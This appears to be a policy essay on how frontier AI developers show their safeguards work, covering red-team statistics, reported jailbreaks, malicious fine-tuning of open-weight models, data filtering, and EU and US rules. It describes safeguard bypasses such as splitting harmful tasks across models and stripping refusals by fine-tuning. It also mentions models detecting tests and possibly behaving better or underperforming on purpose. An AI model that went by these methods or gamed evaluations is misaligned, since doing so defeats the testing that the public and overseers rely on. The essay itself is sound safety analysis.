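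These sums assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one success doesn't make the next more likely. A reusable jailbreak violates that assumption, because once somebody posts it online, nearly every later attempt may succeed. At 10,000 attempts a year, or about 27 a day, a jailbreak might produce 27 successes if the developer blocks it within a day, and more than 800 if the developer misses it for a month. Bans and monitoring may fail at the same time, since they often rely on the filters that the jailbreak evades.

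A red team's attempts may not be independent. If ten people each try 30 versions of one idea, the result is closer to ten independent attempts than to 300. Ten failures show only that the success rate is below about 26%.

Clymer and colleagues deal with the reusable jailbreak by simulating the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers still have weeks of other work to do, so a developer that can respond within one month is in time. This reasoning suits pathogens much better than some cyber-attacks, where a few answers might enable serious damage within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

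### Where the estimates go wrong

The calculation depends on a red team that is at least as good as the attackers. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the model went offline three days after launch, following the jailbreak that led to the US export controls. Anthropic may be right that this jailbreak was narrow, and testers looking for universal jailbreaks could reasonably have given it little attention. But an attacker with one target may need only a narrow jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, whose testers often have inside access, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

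The best reply is to make the red team's job resemble the attacker's and to continue the testing indefinitely. In the example safety case, red-teamers keep working after release and can buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice might. Including purchased jailbreaks is important because a novice who uses an expert's jailbreak is no longer limited by a novice's skill.

If evaluators elicit a model's abilities poorly, the developer may wrongly conclude that it needs no strong safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Results also vary with who tests the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that two chemistry experts found the model's help with weapons scenarios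 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third scored it at zero.

Anthropic avoids this problem for known chemical and biological weapons by assuming that a model could help someone make them, as it did with Claude Opus 4. It does not assume that a model could help experts develop novel weapons, so its assessment of that risk still depends on good elicitation.

Models that recognise tests could make both kinds of evidence unreliable. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the testing company Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model that refuses more readily during tests would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, and one that deliberately performs badly would look less dangerous. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model does either. Clymer and colleagues set the problem aside partly because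 models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing, but their evidence for that dates from 2024. Separate filters are a better answer, because they work the same way whether or not the model detects a test. Red-teamers can also attack the ordinary public product, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Neither point helps much with capability tests.

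Developers also change their safeguards after testing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the offending technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

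The August change may have reduced safety only slightly, since many of the blocked questions were probably harmless. But the June test results are for filters that Anthropic no longer uses. The remedy is to retest, as the British principles call for, and publish the new results alongside the old ones.

Finally, developers evaluate much of their own work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing the company's own tests and a programme of internal and external red-teaming. British testers had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of testing, so an improvement on that model doesn't show that Astra is robust enough. The best defence of self-assessment is that developers know their systems best, and they do sometimes publish unfavourable results. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed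 that Mythos 5.1 handled simple harmful requests somewhat worse than the company's recent models.

### One system card under review

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives reviewers a good deal of information. As with version 5, Fable is the public version of the model, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.

Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and on none of 100 harmful ones.

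By the rule above, no successes in 100 puts the failure rate below about 3% for that attacker and that kind of question. The same calculation doesn't work for Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests, because many of them were presumably steps in the same few attacks.

In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, testers produced a working attack by dividing the job into requests that looked harmless and having a less capable model supply the crucial harmful steps. Anthropic says it expects less capable models to produce comparable results on their own. That may well be true, and it would mean Fable 5.1 added little risk. But testers could have checked by giving the less capable model the same tasks without Fable's help.

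| Question | What Anthropic reports | What a careful reviewer would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with known biological weapons? | Possibly: it scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 is notable | Little, since Anthropic already assumes that it can |
| Do the biology safeguards work? | A list of protections, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | Red-team hours and results, and which version of Fable 5's safeguards this means |
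| Do the hacking safeguards work? | No "critical severity" jailbreak found, in-house or by outside firms | The number of separate tasks, what the testers knew about the filters, and a trial of the weaker model alone |
| Can the model replace rare experts in developing novel weapons? | No, because of weak ideas and poor judgement | A result, chosen in advance, that would have changed the answer |
| Is the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons acceptable? | It is "low, but still not negligible" | An estimate, its assumptions and the limit it has to meet |

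The most serious gap is in biology. Anthropic assumes that the model can help with known weapons, so its case depends on the safeguards. But the card's section on testing their robustness covers only hacking. Anthropic refers readers to an August risk report for its reasoning on biology, and that report may contain the missing evidence. But it describes the company's models and actions as of 15 July, which was probably before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters.

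The statement about critical jailbreaks is also less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. Anthropic says nobody has found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that rates as critical on this scale either, although the US government had that model taken offline over a jailbreak.

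In the tests on novel weapons, the human testers generally used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. They found that this version made overly optimistic plans and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that these faults may be worse in that version, so the released model could be more capable than the one they tested.

The next card, for Mythos 5.2, drew a similar complaint from an outside reader. Graders had estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it, since a reader can't tell whether 30 days would have been too many.

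### Should regulators set a number?

Some older industries have numerical limits on risk. As Ziosi and colleagues recount, US aviation allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of twelve published policies. These thresholds describe what a model can do but leave out other parts of the risk, such as how many people would attempt an attack. This makes it hard to work out how strong the safeguards need to be.

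Supporters of numerical limits can argue that a number fixed in advance is harder to reinterpret after a bad test. It would also let regulators add up the risk from several companies. A fixed baseline would address gradually rising risk, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. OpenAI's framework, for instance, compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

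Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. A stronger reason to doubt numerical thresholds is the amount of testing needed to verify them. Showing that an attack succeeds less than once in a million attempts would take about three million failed attempts in a row. Aviation engineers combine the known failure rates of parts instead of flying for billions of hours to prove that they meet their limit. Nobody has comparable figures for AI safeguards, many of which are new and some of which have no sustained record of real use. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers also adapt to the safeguards against them.

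If a developer had to report expected deaths per year, its figure would therefore be mostly expert guesswork. The developer could choose cautious figures at every step, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

Benchmark scores are easier to verify, and xAI and Magic rely on them more than most companies do. But China's pass marks show that a model can have an excellent average score and still fail against a determined attacker.

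A regulator could set numerical standards for things that testers can measure, even though the sceptics are right that no regulator could verify a legal limit on expected deaths today. For example, it could require that a skilled team with a stated budget and full knowledge of the filters fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours of work, and that the developer block any new one within two days. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, though estimates of expected harm could help in choosing them, but everyone could tell whether a model had passed. Judging by the British results, few of the models released so far would have passed.

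## Can an open-weight model be shown to resist misuse?

A standard based on red-team hours and quick repairs works only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer count on refusals, filters, monitoring or repairs. It has to show that the model cannot give serious help with misuse even after a capable attacker has altered it.

Tests of the released version can be badly misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the company's approximate baseline for human experts.

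Refusals seem to offer little protection in any open-weight model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 of these models in *TamperBench*, including five with extra defences against tampering. They rated how fully each altered model helped with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's result on a general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a business could remove them by accident.

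According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst case for an open-weight model means studying it after malicious fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no such tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by training the model further. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues played this attacker using OpenAI's own training system. They produced a version that almost never refused, then trained for skill in biology and hacking. The biology training focused on using a web browser and finding errors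 in laboratory protocols, and the hacking training used 264 challenges from security competitions.

They wanted to know whether either version would reach the capability level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below that level, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). Some tests also had scores from human experts.

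The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest. It still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The hacking training made little difference. The model had not refused the hacking tasks to begin with, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

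This was a demanding test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training system. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and they did not put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also left out attackers with more resources. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. A novice could then download and use that version without the start-up's skill.

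### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For instance, OpenAI followed METR's recommendations to train the model on material closer to the protocol tests and to separate wrong answers from refusals.

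METR also asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not how close the model came to the High threshold.

The reviewers had a narrow task. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to a confidential draft.

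One of the rejected recommendations deserved more attention. It was to measure how much gpt-oss could help someone who mainly used closed models and turned to an open one when the closed models refused. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the test would have revealed little. That reasoning holds for the stand-in questions, but a real attacker would ask questions that closed models do refuse.

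OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing gpt-oss. Its internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions were below High, and the company found that the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The second finding depended partly on timing. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned model generally better than DeepSeek's, then the leading open-weight model for comparison. But Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI judged that they had caught up.

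In this comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. An attacker could have improved the rival models too, so gpt-oss may have added even less than the results suggest.

OpenAI's conclusions apply only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High capability level if progress continued. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack in government tests. A developer that wants to publish a model like this needs to run its own worst-case test, which may reveal much greater risk.

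### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could try to make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biology and roughly halving the share of several other biology datasets. Yet the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the filtering had little visible effect.

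In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

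The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that filtering had removed. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps (updates to the model's parameters). The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The researchers estimate that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models could withstand with the best protections added after the main training.

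That is a large relative improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They hope instead that attackers will struggle to find suitable text. The research dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That difficulty could well stop a lone novice, but it would probably be less of an obstacle for a state or a well-funded group.

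Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. When a prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, both filtered and unfiltered models could answer it. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

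O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the text could read it without a model. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a novice may need help understanding or applying a paper. OpenAI found that its browsing tool accounted for a good part of the improvement in its biology version. A worst-case test of a filtered model should therefore give it access to the internet, or the test will miss the model's main weakness.

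Filtering also probably works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. It also seems poorly suited to hacking, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which a developer could hardly filter out without making the model worse at writing software.

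### Does the protection last?

Later work has confirmed that filtering weakens a model in the chosen field, but it is much more doubtful that filtering keeps the knowledge out once an attacker has the weights.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power to only one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

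Their fine-tuning results were more mixed. To restore medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much text for a model filtered word by word as for one treated with "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. For a model filtered by document, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much. The models, subjects and measures differed, but 1.5 times is far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported.

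In the newest method, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with regular pauses in training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was twentyfold at this size but only threefold in their smallest model, so it might be larger in a frontier model.

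However, two million tokens is roughly the text of a few hundred research papers. An attacker could collect that much ordinary medical writing in an afternoon, though suitable writing about weapons would be harder to find. When Glarou and Jaggi ran longer attacks on their two largest models, the suppressed models ended up no worse at medical questions than models filtered word by word.

Another approach confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that this resists fine-tuning about as well as data filtering does. With this approach, a developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users.

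Two studies from October 2026 are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that biologists use to study proteins. Several of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, which had also taken part in *Deep Ignorance*. The filtering made the models worse at predictions about viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this cost about $80 in computing time.

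Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The protection would therefore depend almost entirely on how hard the text is to get, which O'Brien and colleagues also identified as the likely obstacle.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They found that an adjustment that took little compute and left the filtered model's answers unchanged let it learn the missing material faster. After the same amount of training, the adjusted model got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar adjustment to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the original filtered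 one. How quickly a model relearns material may therefore be a poor measure of how much knowledge the filter removed.

This is a serious challenge to the original result but doesn't overturn it. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack only three times, for 293 steps instead of 10,000. On questions not used in training, the adjusted filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54% against 60%. They also prove, more generally, that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it.

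Claims about tamper resistance have often failed when outsiders tested them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Bengio and colleagues list the real-world effectiveness of these techniques as a key evidence gap. A regulator should therefore want outsiders to attack an open-weight model before its release, while the developer can still change it.

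A developer can still show something useful if it limits its claim. It might report that specialists spent $1 million and three months fine-tuning the model, gave it internet access and the best biology data they could find, and still could not get it to give novices serious help. That would be good evidence about attackers with similar means at the time of the test, but weaker evidence about the model two years later, when tools and training methods will have improved and the developer still can't withdraw it.

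### The marginal-risk argument

Developers of open-weight models often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless proxy for a dangerous laboratory task with only the internet, and 30% can with the best open-weight model already available. A company's new model would raise that to only 32%, even after determined fine-tuning.

The new model more than triples the novices' success rate compared with having no AI. But attackers can already use the older model, so publishing the new one raises the rate by only two percentage points. The company can weigh that increase against the benefits to researchers and to businesses that want to run a model on their own computers. If the figures are right, this is a sound argument about a single release.

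The figures are hard to get right, though. Wallace and colleagues relied on test scores but acknowledge that other differences could matter, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up. Average scores can also mislead because an attacker can use several models, so a new one that is best at a single difficult step could add more risk than its average suggests. In OpenAI's study, no open-weight model was best at everything, and gpt-oss did significantly better than the others on one test of laboratory troubleshooting.

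A deeper objection is that small increases add up. Suppose five more companies each publish a model that raises the novices' success rate by another two points. The rate climbs from 32% to 42%. If experts had agreed beforehand that 40% was too dangerous, the rate would now be over that limit, yet the last company could defend its release with the same argument as the first. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so two competitors could keep citing each other's models to justify their own.

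This could happen without anyone being dishonest. OpenAI's comparison became more favourable during its study because two competitors published stronger models. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually raise the risk to a dangerous level.

An absolute limit would stop the sixth company in the example. But if a developer in another country has already published a model at 45%, withholding one at 42% protects almost nobody. The limit works best if most developers accept it before anyone crosses it. Once someone has crossed it, a government can still refuse to let the figure rise further, but it would have to rely mainly on other defences, such as controls on laboratory materials, to protect against models already published.

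## How do the rules treat open-weight release?

No law in the EU or the United States forbids developers from publishing a model's weights. But many of the duties described so far are based on the assumption that the developer still controls the model. The EU imposes the most duties of this kind.

### Open weights under the EU Code

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties under Article 55 as one that keeps them private. Many open-weight models would not qualify as open source anyway. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

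The safety chapter of the Code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, addresses open weights in scattered clauses. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, and signatories must consider how they will distribute the model. Most of the measure's example safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals, hold up poorly against such attacks once the weights are public, and filtering the training data helps only to a degree. Read strictly, the measure would rule out releasing the weights of any model that would be unacceptably dangerous without its safeguards.

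Another example in Measure 5.1 is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The developer offers hosted access, looks for misuse, and publishes the weights later if it finds nothing serious. The Code does not specify how long the developer should wait or which findings should make it cancel publication.

If a model's risk becomes unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page and change the licence for new users, but everyone who already has the weights keeps them, so the developer has to get the original release decision right. When setting its safety margin, a cautious developer would assume that people will switch off the safeguards.

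The Code's examples of monitoring after release suit open-weight models better. They include searching software repositories, known malware and public forums, and collecting reports that people have broken the model's terms of use. A developer could find an altered copy of its model this way, but it would almost never detect a novice using a copy on a private server to ask about pathogens.

People who modify published weights usually take on no duties of their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

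The Code is more lenient about theft. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model's weights from thieves, but it exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one, but models are rarely worse at everything, and the commitment doesn't define "inferior". The exemption also means that when a Chinese company releases a stronger open-weight model, European and American companies may no longer have to protect some of their own. It covers only security, so signatories must still have adequate safeguards against misuse.

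### The American position

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order had commissioned a study from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the marginal risk of open models, decide what evidence would call for action, and keep the option of restricting them later.

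The NTIA's answer was reasonable as long as somebody did the monitoring. President Trump rescinded the order six months later. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models are the closest thing to that monitoring, but the government has not said publicly what result would lead it to restrict an American model.

Federal policy now favours open models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and calls for a supportive environment for open models. It argues that these models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so the United States should have leading ones of its own.

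NIST's voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, advises developers to consider releasing a model in stages, so that they can learn from limited access before releasing the weights, a step they cannot reverse.

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could also apply to open-weight models, but defenders would need the head start more than they do with a hosted model. Suppose a developer gives trusted partners a hosted version on 1 March, after the government has had its 30 days, and publishes the weights on 1 April. Hospitals and banks would have a month to find and repair flaws in their networks, which may be too short for a rural hospital. Attackers could then download the model and remove its refusals within days, whereas with a hosted model they would still face the developer's filters after launch.

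The review would also be the government's last chance to act. In June the government got Claude Fable 5 taken offline within hours, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. Export controls would help little. The Biden administration's rescinded rule on model weights exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, much as Commitment 6 does.

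California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat open and closed models the same. A large developer has to publish its framework and a report on its model in either case. SB 53's cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased" weights, so it no longer applies once the developer publishes them. Both laws conflict less with open release than the failed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. This is mainly because they require less of all developers.

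### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on its own servers on 6 October 2026. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026), but published them on 29 October. Delaying publication of the weights, as Mistral did for about three weeks, is one of the safeguards the Code lists.

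According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mistral said it had observed since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems. It promised to tighten the safeguards over the coming months and published the weights anyway. Anyone who runs the model privately gets the improvements only by installing a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

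Evidence from the preview also came from a weaker model than the one people can now download. According to Mistral's announcement, three weeks of extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, from 28% to 41%.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models it tested. The requests came from three public test sets, and Mistral tested the model as released, so the figure doesn't cover versions that others have fine-tuned. Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94% on the same test, yet it had tried to develop exploits in the government tests in July. Perhaps the requests in the public test sets were openly criminal, while the government testers' tasks looked more like ordinary security work. Whatever the reason, the 96.6% figure is weak evidence that Large 4 would refuse a capable attacker.

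The better defence of the release is its low marginal risk. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51% on an index of skill at finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, while two Chinese open-weight models scored 56% and 57%. Attackers could therefore already get better free models, at least by this measure.

Large 4 also shows that the word "inferior" in Commitment 6 is hard to apply. Cornelißen reports that the model scored 26 on a general index of ability, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32. But it led the open models on a demanding coding test, with 19.7% to DeepSeek's 19.3%. Before publication, Mistral could have argued that it did not need to protect the weights, and the AI Office could have argued that it did.

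### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon launched Ergo and published its weights on 1 December. The main table in the launch post (Amazon, 2026) compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks, which cover programming, science and office work but not misuse.

According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), the use policy in Ergo's licence prohibits fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately getting around the model's safeguards. By 2 December, people were sharing versions with the safeguards bypassed on the hosting site Hugging Face. Using one breaches the licence, which gives Amazon grounds to complain but does not stop someone planning a crime.

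Amazon has made broader promises. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how it assesses severe risks from its most advanced models. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it puts appropriate safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches its danger thresholds. That promise is very hard to keep for an open-weight model, because the safeguards would have to keep working when people try to remove them. If Ergo reached a threshold, Amazon arguably should not have published it.

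The company has published a relevant evaluation of another model. In January, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite on CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research. The same evaluation of Ergo, run before and after malicious fine-tuning, would be much more useful to a regulator than the use policy.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. The model scored higher than Ergo on most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, though Ergo did better on Amazon's private tests. The most informative public evidence about misuse of Kimi models comes from outsiders, such as the government tests of K3, an older model than K3.1 Pro.

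METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. Amazon was among them, but Mistral and Moonshot were not. Mistral had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one.

### Which duties applied?

A rough estimate suggests that the two Western models are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and below the American states' threshold of 10^26. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, so it would pass the EU's threshold after about 30 trillion tokens and the states' after about 300 trillion. Developers of other large models have reported training on tens of trillions of tokens.

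The number of chips gives another estimate for Large 4, which Mistral trained on 3,800 Nvidia processors. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, which is plausible for recent chips, the total would pass 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in about ten months. Both estimates are uncertain, and the one for Ergo leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal of computation.

| | Mistral Large 4 | Amazon Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
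|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 29 October, after a preview | 1 December, at launch | Due by 4 November |
| EU | Article 55, through the Code | Article 55, through the Code | Article 55, if above 10^25 and offered in the EU |
| California | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Unclear |
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

If the estimates are right, Mistral and Amazon had to assess their models fully and prepare Model Reports for the AI Office. Mistral's Report was probably due by 6 October, since a public preview makes a model available. Mistral should then have reconsidered its assessment before 29 October, because it had trained the model further and was about to give up control of it. The public cannot check whether it did, because the Reports are confidential.

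Amazon would have trouble arguing that Ergo is not on the EU market, since a subsidiary in Luxembourg licenses it to European users. Ergo's licence includes a warning that the model is not meant for uses the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. That warning concerns a different part of the Act and has no effect on Article 55.

Amazon easily meets the revenue test in California's SB 53, but it would owe a transparency report for Ergo only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Ergo, which Amazon considers the strongest American open-weight model for coding, may therefore fall outside the law. California's AB 1 would probably cover such models because its threshold is lower.

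### Why publish the weights?

Supporters of open release can point to the research it has made possible. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models because their weights were public, and Rosati and colleagues could show that a promising defence was weaker than its developers thought. CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone for permission, whereas a company that chooses its own testers can also choose how much they see.

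Outsiders can also scrutinize a model without its weights being published. The Code already gives independent evaluators access to released models, but the developer chooses the evaluators, and anyone it turned down could not check its claims. Researchers studying how well safeguards survive fine-tuning have no good substitute for the weights themselves.

Independence is probably the stronger argument for open-weight release. Fable 5's customers lost access because of a dispute between one company and one government. A hospital that runs Ergo on its own servers could not lose access that way. It can also keep patient records in the building and train the model on its own data. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta) cites a survey by the research firm Futurum, which found that 42% of the businesses surveyed regularly use open-weight models.

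Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology, though less so than supporters sometimes suggest. Mistral requires any business that sells access to hosted models to get a separate licence, and Amazon requires the same of hosts with revenue of more than $20 million. Ergo's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, and Gupta puts the price of a suitable server at $400,000 to $500,000. Gupta also cites a test in which running the model privately cost about twice as much as renting it from Amazon.

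### Why restrict them?

The main argument for restricting open-weight release is that published weights can't be recalled. OpenAI and Anthropic could fix ChatGPT Agent and Fable 5 after outsiders found weaknesses, but a developer that finds a similar problem in published weights can only warn people.

This matters because people keep learning what a model can do after its release. There might be a 5% chance, for example, that someone will find a way to make a model seriously useful to terrorists. A company that hosts the model can respond if that happens, whereas a company that has published the weights has accepted the risk for everyone, indefinitely. Delaying publication by six months has drawbacks too, but the company can still publish afterward.

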